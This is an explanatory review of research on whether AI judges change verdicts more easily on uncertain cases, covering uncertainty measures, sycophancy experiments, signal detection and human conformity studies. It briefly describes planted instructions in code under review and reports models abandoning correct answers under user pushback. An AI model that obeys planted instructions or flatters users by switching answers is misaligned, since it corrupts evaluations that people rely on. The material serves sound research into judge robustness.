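# Are AI judges easiest to sway when the right answer is uncertain?

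## AI judges and the different senses of an uncertain case

An AI judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to score, classify or compare pieces of work. The work may be a chatbot's answer, a school essay, a social media post or a change to a computer program. The practice spread after 2023, when early tests showed that strong models agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). AI judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, but anyone who relies on them needs to know what besides the quality of the work can change a verdict, and whether verdicts change more easily in uncertain cases than in clear ones.

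Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result. With one candidate, the result is usually a score or a yes/no verdict; with two, a choice, sometimes with a tie allowed; and with more, a ranking or a selection. In practice, the model receives all of this as one block of text. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model is told to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its reasoning before the number. A pairwise prompt shows two responses labelled A and B. Another version adds a reference answer for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may fail.

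Whatever the format, a threshold turns the judge's leaning into a verdict. The threshold may be a pass mark of 6, the line between removing a post and keeping it, or the point at which the judge starts to prefer A to B. A case is borderline when the judge's leaning is close to the threshold, for whatever reason.

### Where AI judges work

AI judges were first used in benchmarks, the standard tests that rank language models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes two of the best known. In MT-Bench, a judge rates a model's answers to 80 two-turn prompts from 1 to 10. In Arena-Hard, the judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed older model, and the model's score is its share of wins.

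Judges also supply rewards in training. No program can check whether medical advice is complete and safe, so developers have a judge score each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria) and train the model toward higher scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five different judges with identical rubrics. Its score on a medical benchmark rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The gap between the highest and lowest final scores was slightly larger than the smallest gain from training.

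In content moderation, the verdict is mostly yes or no. By March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun testing tools built on language models to enforce its rules and planned to use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still review content, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Code review is a looser example of judging, because its output is more a list of faults than a grade. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of AI agents that examines each proposed change to a program. Anthropic runs this system on nearly every change its own engineers make. The agents receive the altered lines and the surrounding code, and return either findings in order of severity or a short note that they found none.

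Four kinds of influence can reach a judge in these settings:

- An irrelevant cue is a feature of the presentation that has no bearing on quality, such as which of two answers comes first.
- Pushback is a message that disputes a verdict after the judge has given it: "Are you sure? I thought B was better."
- Persuasive text argues for a verdict from inside or beside the work, as when an essay opens by assuring the reader that three professors have checked every step.
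- A planted instruction, also called prompt injection, tells the judge what to decide. A comment in a program might read "reviewers should approve this change".

### Four things "uncertain" can mean

In the simplest sense, a case is uncertain when the judge's own answers to it vary. For example, a model asked the same question ten times, with no pressure, might answer A six times and B four times. Its baseline uncertainty is how divided its answers are across these repetitions.

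Another sense concerns the work. Two essays may be so close in quality that hardly anything separates them, whoever does the judging.

A case can also be uncertain because competent people disagree about it, or because no settled truth exists. Whether a post is "hate speech" may depend on which reasonable definition a reader uses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two sources of this uncertainty. A word may have several distinct meanings ("harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm), or it may have one meaning with unclear boundaries, as "tall" does.

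Finally, a case may have a definite answer that the judge lacks the knowledge to find. For example, a judge that cannot follow one step of a proof may be unable to tell whether the proof is valid.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses the statistical term *aleatoric* uncertainty for real disagreement among experts, which more labels cannot remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty for the judge's ignorance, which more labels reduce. The division is not perfectly clean. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that a vague question can become clear once somebody specifies what it means.

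These conditions often occur together, which is why one word has served for all of them. But any two can come apart.

A model's answers are not always divided when a question lacks a settled answer. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a necessary detail removed. On the last version, the models almost never asked what the question meant. They settled on one reading and answered it confidently, so items that people label ambiguous are often not uncertain for the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for the general pattern, in which a model reduces a contested term to a single reading. A model's answers can also vary when the truth is not in dispute. Asked to name a desert animal, a model may say camel on one run and fennec fox on the next, and both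 are acceptable.

A model can lack the knowledge to answer a question correctly and still give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such mistakes self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 random samples for each question that a model had got wrong, and looked for cases in which every sample repeated the same wrong answer. Across nine models of the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

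An AI judge can also choose consistently between two answers of nearly equal quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 29 pairs of answers chosen to be closely matched. When the models scored each answer separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When they had to name the better answer, one model gave the same result in all 50 trials for 8 of the pairs, and the other did so for 10. For some other pairs, the results were split almost evenly.

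Simple thought experiments show how the remaining senses differ. Two summaries that differ only by a comma are nearly equal in quality, and nobody disputes it. Readers may disagree about whether a blunt or a gentle reply to a grieving person is better, even though each of them sees a wide gap between the two. If one proof is sound and another has a fatal flaw in a step the judge can't follow, the proofs differ greatly in quality but the judge can't see it. Lail's framework separates disagreement from ignorance precisely, because a judge that correctly predicts a 50–50 split among experts has made no error. A judge that must guess the bias of a loaded die without any description of it is ignorant of something on which experts with the measurements would agree.

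### How researchers measure each one

Repeated sampling is the direct measure of baseline uncertainty. Suppose a judge answers a two-way question several times, and p is the share of runs that give one of the answers. The entropy of the answers, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

If 10 of 10 answers agree, p is 1 and both terms are 0 (by convention, 0 × log 0 counts as 0), so H = 0. If 9 of 10 agree, the terms are 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, so H is about 0.47. If the answers split 5 to 5, each term is 0.5 and H = 1, the maximum for two options. H rises fastest when the answers are close to unanimous, so one dissenting answer in ten is enough to bring it almost halfway to the maximum.

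A measured entropy of zero over ten runs does not establish that a judge is certain, because a judge that gives its usual answer 90% of the time in the long run will still produce ten identical answers in about 35% of such tests. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times for this reason, and also reported the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict. Yagubyan calls that share a "flip rate", which can be confusing because the term is more useful for the share of verdicts that change after some influence is applied. Instability persists even when the temperature, the control for random variation in a model's output, is set to zero. Ayyagari ran each item ten times at that setting and found instability on identical input ranging from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending mainly on the judge.

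Token probabilities may give the same information from a single run. A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Liu and colleagues take the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 at the place where the judge writes its rating, and compute the mean and the variance. Their confidence measure is 1/(1 + variance). A judge with all its probability on 4 has a confidence of 1. A judge with half on 3 and half on 5 has the same mean rating but a variance of 1, so its confidence is 0.5.

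The probability of a judge's verdict token can be a poor measure of uncertainty because judges often write their reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which tried twice and failed to find hesitation at the verdict token, argues that the token merely copies a conclusion already fixed by the preceding text. In *VERDI* (2026), with verdicts in a structured format, 99.4% to 100% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, so they were nearly constant. Running the judge again from the start, including its reasoning, avoids this problem but takes more computation.

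An easier method is to ask the judge how confident it is. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) prompts judges for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with the verdict. Lail tested how reliable such scores are, using 500 simulated three-sided dice whose biases were known exactly. The judge, a 2026 OpenAI model, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall.

| Description of the die | Judge's error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
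|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak (only that the die is weighted) | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

When the judge had no information about the die, it predicted an even spread and was almost certain of it. When it was told only that the die was weighted, its predictions were no less accurate, but its confidence fell to almost zero. When the description was detailed enough for nearly perfect predictions, its confidence was 15. These results come from one model and one style of prompt, but they are enough to show that stated confidence can't be taken at face value.

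Those numbers lack calibration, the match between a judge's stated or measured confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated judge is right on about 80% of the verdicts to which it attaches 80% confidence. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that token probabilities are informative but not inherently well calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. A judge that reports 50% on every item of an evenly balanced yes/no test is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Calibration also requires a correct label to check against. Where people are truly split, no single label is correct, so Lail instead compares the predicted split with the real one. Consistency is separate from calibration. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*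 cites a study of two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel. In measurement theory, which Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply to AI judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, such a judge is reliable but not valid.

The usual measure of how close two pieces of work are in quality is the gap between their scores. The scores can come from the judge, which rates each piece separately. Yagubyan's two judges produced average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Scores can also come from people. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses school texts that teachers had compared two at a time for ease of reading. A standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry, gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text i beats text j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ−θⱼ)). A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1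 about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Because these strengths come from people's choices, a small gap here is the same thing as divided opinion. To separate near-equality from human disagreement, an experimenter needs another measure of quality, such as the number of tests that a program passes.

Measuring human disagreement requires several people to label each item. ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Lail also used, has 100 labels for each pair, enough to show how people's answers are distributed. Most studies have far fewer. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, classified texts from 14 political science studies themselves. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric. On one task, clearer instructions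 raised agreement from 0.27 to 0.64, so some of the apparent disagreement about texts comes from unclear instructions.

Disagreement among models can be used as a substitute for disagreement among people. Nakamura and colleagues gave the same texts to 13 models and computed 2p(1−p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This gives 0.14 for a 12-to-1 vote and 0.50 for a 7-to-6 vote. In the tasks with better human agreement, the measure averaged 0.075 on texts where the three students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split, so it tracks human disagreement fairly well. Comparing models can also reveal gaps in knowledge that asking one model repeatedly would miss. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model made the same error every time and found that a larger model from another family consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. A split among models therefore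 doesn't show by itself whether the question is contested or some of the models lack a fact.

### The question in testable form

An experimenter can measure the uncertainty of each item before any influence is present, apply the same influence to every item, such as a fixed sentence of pushback, and test whether the flip rate or the shift in the judge's leaning rises with each kind of uncertainty. The judge's leaning is the probability that it gives a particular verdict. For example, a judge that chose A in 90% of runs before the pushback and 75% after it has shifted its leaning without changing its majority verdict.

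Both outcomes need a matched control, a rerun identical in everything except the influence. Even without any influence, a judge that splits 5 to 5 changes its verdict on half of all reruns, and one that splits 9 to 1 does so on 18%. Without the control, these changes would be mistaken for susceptibility. The choice of items matters as much. An experiment that picks its hard cases by human disagreement tests only whether judges are easier to sway where humans disagree, and the judge may have given the same verdict on every run of those items.

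## Why the same push changes close verdicts more often

An influence can push a judge equally hard in every case and still change far more of the close verdicts, because they need a smaller push to cross the threshold. Researchers who find more changes on borderline cases therefore have to rule out this explanation before concluding that uncertainty makes a judge easier to influence.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge passes a piece of work with probability p. Its leaning is the log-odds of a pass,

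L = ln(p / (1−p))

which is zero when p is one half, positive when the judge favours a pass and negative when it favours a fail. An influence, say a note calling the work careless, subtracts a fixed amount from L. That amount is the push. If the result is still above zero, the judge's usual verdict is still a pass. If it is below zero, the verdict has flipped. Log-odds suit this purpose because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A push of 1 divides the odds of a pass by about 2.7, wherever the judge started.

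| Probability of a pass before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.60 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The push flips the verdict that started at 0.60 but not the ones that started at 0.95 and 0.99. A push of 1 can flip only verdicts that start between 0.50 and 0.73. Flipping the one at 0.99 would take a push of more than 4.6.

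The same push also changes the probability more when it starts near the middle. Since p = 1/(1 + e^−L), the slope of p with respect to L is p(1−p), and a small push b changes the probability by about p(1−p) × b. The slope peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, which is about 25 times its value of 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The approximation is rougher for larger pushes, and a push of 1 lowers the probability most when it starts at about 0.62. A judge that is equally open to influence on every case will therefore look most manipulable on borderline ones, whether the experimenter counts flips or measures changes in probability.

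For the same reason, a susceptible judge can look robust if most of its test cases are clear. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put moral dilemmas to ten frontier models and varied the form of the question, for example by asking whether the model approved of an action or opposed it. Huang used separate numerical ratings to estimate each model's stance θ on each dilemma, and fitted the yes/no answers with the curve p = σ((θ ± m)/s). Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, m is the offset that the form of the question adds or subtracts, and s sets how gradually the model switches between answers. The form made little visible difference where a model was decided and a large difference where it was nearly tied between yes and no. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a small average bias, but it was nearly tied on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggested two large offsets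 in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini also had a small average bias, but it was nearly tied on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so any susceptibility would have been easy to see.

### Constant push, growing push and override

The push may grow with uncertainty instead of staying constant, because a judge that doesn't strongly favor either verdict may give more weight to whatever else it reads. The same note might then lower the log-odds by 2 for a judge at 0.50, taking it to 0.12, but by only 0.2 for a judge at 0.95, taking it to 0.94.

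The influence may also override the judge's assessment altogether, as when a judge obeys an order to fail the work, and then the margin no longer matters. If an override leaves a 10% chance of a pass whatever the judge's earlier leaning, the log-odds of a pass fall by 2.2 when that chance started at 50% and by 5.1 when it started at 95%.

| Account | Shift in log-odds as the margin grows | Where verdicts flip |
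|---|---|---|
| Constant push | Stays the same | Only where the margin is smaller than the push |
| Push that grows with uncertainty | Shrinks | Mostly on close cases |
| Override | Grows in step with the margin | About equally often at every margin |

Flip rates can't distinguish between the top two rows, since both predict more flips on close cases, but shifts in log-odds can. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured these shifts on multiple-choice questions, using 13 versions of small open models. They read the probability of each answer letter with and without the sentence "I think the answer is B" in the prompt. The margin is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, in log-odds, without that sentence, and the push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. They sorted the questions that each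 model had answered correctly into fifths by margin. Within each model, the push from a wrong suggestion was close to constant, varying by at most a factor of two or three across the fifths, while the margin grew several-fold and the flip rate fell steeply.

Post-trained models (those trained further to act as assistants) switched more often when the same sentence came as a reply, after they had already answered. They then changed to the suggested wrong answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, against 12% to 52% when the sentence was in the prompt. The post-trained versions of one model, OLMo-2, switched on every one of their most firmly held answers, as would be expected from an override. One Qwen model still resisted more when its margin was larger. So which account fits may depend on the form of influence as well as the model, and results for one form may not carry over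 to another. The questions were also factual, and each answer was read from a single token, so a judge that reasons before its verdict may respond differently.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also tests whether the push is constant. Six base models, which had no assistant training, and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. A judge that took these figures at face value would multiply its odds of "AI" by 16 for every text when the share rose from 20% to 80%, a push of 2.77 in log-odds. Each base model shifted by less, between 0.18 and 1.40 on average, but by nearly the same amount from text to text. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by more than 2.77, and by quite different amounts on different texts. Some of that variation may arise because post-trained models gave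 more extreme log-odds in general. A unit of log-odds is not equally large for every model, so comparisons are safest between items judged by the same model.

A model can flip less often than another simply because it starts further from the threshold. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer by about two to twenty. Post-trained models therefore flipped less than their base versions when the suggestion was in the prompt, even though it pushed them at least as hard. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result by splitting robustness into the margin in favour of the truth and the sensitivity to manipulation. The gain in margin from instruction tuning was roughly seven times the gain in resistance. If a model's confident answer is wrong, a larger margin also makes the error harder to correct.

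### Verdicts that change with no push at all

All three accounts describe how an influence affects a judge's leaning. But AI judges also change some verdicts when they are rerun with nothing altered, and these changes are concentrated in close cases too. The most detailed evidence is in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), which used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared an answer from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) with one from o3-mini (the baseline). The answers never changed. The judge saw each pair in both orders and chose one of five labels each time, which Yorke scored from −2 (the baseline is significantly better) to 2 (the candidate is significantly better). The candidate wins if the average of the two scores is above zero, loses if it is below zero and ties if it is exactly zero. The margin is the average's distance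 from zero.

Yorke ran the judge under eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices:

- Arena-Hard's own criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict alone
- no description of the task, or a sentence calling it coding assistance

The default setup, with Arena-Hard's criteria, reasoning and no description, ran three times, and each of the other setups ran twice. All 17 runs were on one day in October 2026, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero.

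The candidate's overall score in the three default runs was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between any two of these runs. The overall score hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward the candidate and 49 toward the baseline. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. About a quarter of the prompts kept the same outcome across all 17 runs.

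Yorke took each prompt's margin from the third default run and counted changes between the other two:

| Margin | Outcomes changed on an unchanged rerun | Extra changes under other instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 21.5 |
| 1 | 17.6% | 23.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10.3 |

The middle column shows test–retest noise, which is how often a judge changes its verdict when given the same prompt again. It is about eight times higher for the closest verdicts than for the clearest. If an experimenter added a sentence of flattery that had no effect, 43% of the ties and about 5% of the clearest verdicts would still change because of this noise.

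The last column gives the average number of verdict changes across the seven other sets of instructions, minus the changes that reruns alone produce. This excess is largest at a margin of 1, and at a margin of 0 it is less than twice the excess at a margin of 2. Close verdicts are still more sensitive to the instructions than clear ones, but by much less than the raw counts suggest. New instructions don't push verdicts toward one side, so we can't use this column to choose between the three accounts.

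The share of the raw change that is noise varies by instruction. Adding the coding description changed 23.3% of outcomes, and putting accuracy first changed 26.9%. By Yorke's estimate, reruns alone account for about four fifths of the first figure and three quarters of the second. Asking for the verdict alone changed 41.6%, which is 28.2 points above the noise, mainly because the judge called far more ties. That version of the prompt also removed several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

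The 21.2% is probably high for AI judges in general. Yorke chose two models whose published comparison was nearly even, which makes close calls common. Each outcome also combines two calls to the judge, and a tie in one order with a slight preference in the other counts as a win. Counting such cases as ties lowers the rate to 19.3%. In the setups that asked for the verdict alone, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But some items can be very unstable even when the average is low. On the same family of benchmarks, the verdicts of Ayyagari's main judge differed in 4.9% of comparisons between two runs, but in about 40% when the count included only items on which its verdict had ever changed. Neither study shows whether those items are ambiguous or the judge is merely unstable on them.

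### What a sound test needs

A matched control removes this noise from the comparison. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, for example, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a conversation with only the line of pressure deleted. A control can also separate the effect of naming an option from the effect of endorsing it. Yao and colleagues included a sentence that named an option without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B". That sentence alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B. Against a control with no added sentence, the whole effect would have looked like deference to the professor.

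The experimenter should measure uncertainty on different runs from those used to count changed verdicts. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time on each of 100 items. Two runs will disagree on about 18 of them. If the experimenter labels those 18 "uncertain" and the rest "certain", the uncertain group has a flip rate of 100% and the certain group a rate of zero, even though the items are all equally uncertain. On fresh runs, both groups would have about the same flip rate. Yagubyan's comparison of easy and hard questions has this weakness. Yagubyan defines a question as hard if the judges departed from their majority verdict in at least 10% of runs, then reports from the same runs that hard questions had a flip rate of 23.6% and easy ones 2.9%. Yorke avoids the problem by using a third run to measure the margin.

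Evaluations should report how far the judge's leaning shifts as well as how often its verdict flips. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested models that judge images and text together. In cases where the decision stayed the same, answer probabilities still moved by an average of 3 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model and the cue. A flip rate would not include these shifts. *BASIL* (2025) measures the shift as the log-odds after the model is given a user's opinion minus the log-odds before.

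Raw counts of changed verdicts exaggerate the influence on borderline cases, but subtracting the control can understate that influence or even hide it. The judge that passes a piece of work in 60% of runs passes it in 36% after a push of 1. One run with the push and one without will disagree 53% of the time, but two runs without the push already disagree 48% of the time. The excess is only 5 points, although the probability of a pass has fallen by 24 points. The excess equals (2p−1)(p−p′), where p is the probability of a pass before the push and p′ is the probability after it. At p = 0.5 it is always zero, because any verdict disagrees with a coin flip half the time. At p = 0.95, the same push lowers the probability by only 8 points, but the excess is 7 points. Yorke's correction, which subtracts the average noise of both setups, doesn't vanish at 0.5, but it doesn't show which way the push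 moved the verdicts.

The simplest remedy is to estimate p and p′ directly from the share of runs that end in each verdict, with and without the influence. This takes many runs when the verdict is clear. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), detecting a push of 1 on a single item takes about 65 runs in each condition from a start of 0.50, and about 1,000 in each from a start of 0.99. Pooling many items reduces the number of runs needed per item, but researchers can learn little from ten runs per item about whether clear cases are immune.

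Scores must also have room to move both ways. Praise can't raise an essay that already has 10 out of 10, so a zero effect on such essays is uninformative. In a third of Laubrock's comparisons, the stated share of AI texts appeared to have no effect because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share. A good test therefore includes items on both sides of the threshold and influences that favor each verdict. The direction of an effect can also be unexpected. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports how much cues changed the share of verdicts for the responses that carried them. For the median of the 2026 judges, the change ranged across tests from a rise of 7 percentage points to a fall of 68.

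### Shifted criterion or weaker discrimination

An influence that makes a judge less accurate may have made it stricter or more lenient, or it may have made it worse at telling good work from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these effects. When a judge looks for flaws, rejecting flawed work is a hit and rejecting sound work is a false alarm. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas as

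d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The sensitivity, d′, is how far apart flawed and sound work lie on the judge's internal scale. The criterion, c, is where the judge draws the line between them, and here a negative value means that it rejects readily. The formulas assume that the scores of flawed and sound work are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal spreads.

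| Judge | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the influence | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Shifted criterion | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | 81% |
| Weaker discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |

In this invented example, both influences double the false alarms. The judge whose pass mark shifted still ranks the work as well as before, so moving the mark back would undo the damage, but no pass mark would undo it for the judge that has become worse at telling good work from bad.

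A constant push moves good and bad work equally and keeps their order, so it shifts the criterion (c). A complete override drives sensitivity (d′) to zero, because the judge rejects sound and flawed work at the same rate. A push that grows with uncertainty can also preserve the order of the items, and then only the log-odds of individual items, not d′ and c, can distinguish it from a constant push. Laubrock's data fit a shift in the criterion fairly well. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move in every condition, changing the stated share of AI texts reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 and sensitivity in 3.

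Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied these measures to AI judges that check another model's work. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked them. The researchers expected that such accounts might make the judges miss more errors, but the judges caught at least 99% of them at every level of detail. False alarms on good recommendations rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so the loss came from a shift in the criterion. The effect was concentrated in the three models with downloadable weights, and the two Claude models barely changed. Because text written in favour of a recommendation made the judges more likely to reject it,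 an experiment that counted only wrongly approved work would have missed the effect. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always easy to see, so the near-perfect detection may not extend to errors that are harder to find.

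## Ambiguity and influence in experiments on people

Psychologists have studied since the 1930s whether people are easier to sway when they are unsure. Their experiments suggest several reasons why uncertainty might matter, but they also show a kind of influence that can change people's answers even to questions almost everyone gets right alone.

### Moving lights and plain lines

In 1935 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but such a light seems to drift in complete darkness, so nobody could check an estimate. People who judged together settled on similar distances. According to a Macmillan textbook, they used one another's estimates as information about the light. This kind of influence usually leads to private acceptance, in which people change what they believe as well as what they say.

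In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Solomon Asch (1956) used a task with an obvious answer. He asked groups of male students which of three lines was as long as a standard line. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others followed a script, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn. The wrong lines were off by 3/4 of an inch to 1 3/4 inches. When 37 other students judged the lines without hearing anyone else, they erred 0.7% of the time. The 123 subjects in the groups erred on 36.8% of the trials where the majority was wrong.

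Subjects varied widely around these averages. Twenty-nine never gave in, and six gave in every time. Psychology textbooks tend to stress the yielding. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a survey of 20 textbooks in which 16 mentioned that about 75% of the subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied the majority at least once.

In a smaller experiment with 18 subjects, Asch varied how obvious the answer was. Subjects said whether one line was longer than, shorter than, or equal to another, after the majority had called the longer line shorter or the shorter line longer. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

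| Real difference in length | 3-inch standard | 5-inch | 7-inch | 9-inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 inches | 41.7% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| 0.50 inches | 25.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.75 inches | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27.8% |

Asch considered all these differences easy to see, but he concluded that visible differences still vary in "unquestionability", which begins to matter once other people dispute what someone sees. Yielding therefore depended on the size of the difference, even among easy judgments, but it stopped falling at about 25%. At the largest difference, four or five of the 18 subjects still gave a wrong answer on each comparison. One possible explanation is that a few people follow a majority whatever they see, while the rest give in only when the answer is less plain. This fits the main experiment, where subjects who yielded early mostly went on yielding. But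 18 subjects are too few to establish whether the explanation is right.

### Two reasons to agree

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) provides the usual explanation for why people yield on both kinds of task. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but a person can say something to please a group without believing it, or believe an opponent without wanting to please them.

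Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with 101 students and varied the social setting. Each student judged the lines twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, and faced 12 wrong majority answers each time. Students who sat face to face with the majority made an average of 7.1 errors in its direction out of a possible 24. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons averaged 5.9. A third set of students also sat behind partitions, but the researchers promised theater tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors, and these students averaged 12.5.

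The prize for accuracy roughly doubled the errors. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to normative influence, because 7 of the 15 students offered the prize wrote that they felt an obligation to the group, and none of the students without a prize did. Errors rose from 2.8 to 5.6 out of 12 when the lines were in view and from 3.2 to 6.9 when students judged from memory, so the pressure didn't depend on poor evidence.

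Deutsch and Gerard also predicted that people who are less certain of their own judgment are more open to both kinds of influence. Across all conditions, students averaged 2.6 errors when judging from memory and 2.2 with the lines in view. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and some of it may be ordinary forgetting. Deutsch and Gerard counted only errors that matched the majority's, but they reported no matched control to show how often students judging alone from memory would make the same errors.

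They also predicted a limit to the effect of uncertainty, but had no data to test it. Someone who thinks a question is hard for everybody has little reason to trust other people's answers more than their own. Informational influence should therefore be strongest when people doubt themselves but not their source.

Committing to an answer had a much larger effect than whether students judged the lines from memory or in view. When the students behind partitions first wrote their own answers on a signed sheet they would hand in, their errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Yielding also carried over from one series to the next. Students who began with the memory series made 5.7 errors in total, and those who began with the lines in view made 4.1.

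### When caring about accuracy backfires

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that an incentive for accuracy made people conform less to a wrong majority when the task was easy, but more when it was hard. Participants had to recognize a person they had just seen, as an eyewitness does at a police lineup, after confederates of the researchers had picked the wrong person. A second study found the increase again.

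The likely reason is that motivation makes people look for the best evidence. If they have had a good look at the person, the best evidence is their own memory, and trying harder helps them rely on it. If they have had only a brief glimpse, trying harder adds little, and they may trust the agreement of several other witnesses more. Less motivated participants had less reason to consult anyone.

This seems to conflict with Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, in which a prize increased errors even when the lines were in view. But that prize depended on the whole group's score, so it created a duty to the group as well as a reason to be accurate. An incentive that rewards only the individual doesn't create that duty.

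### Cues and arguments

Persuasion researchers study what happens when people receive arguments as well as other people's opinions. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) recall that, in the leading theories around 1980, people changed their minds by understanding and evaluating arguments. Researchers then proposed two theories, known as dual-process models, in which people sometimes change their minds with less effort.

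Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two routes to persuasion. People weigh the arguments on the central route and respond to cues such as the speaker's credentials or appearance on the peripheral route. They take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think about the message.

Chaiken's (1980) heuristic-systematic model makes a similar division. Systematic processing is the effortful evaluation of a message's content. Heuristic processing applies a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". In Chaiken's experiments, people with a personal stake in the topic relied mainly on the arguments, while people without one relied more on whether they liked the communicator. Opinions based on the arguments also lasted longer.

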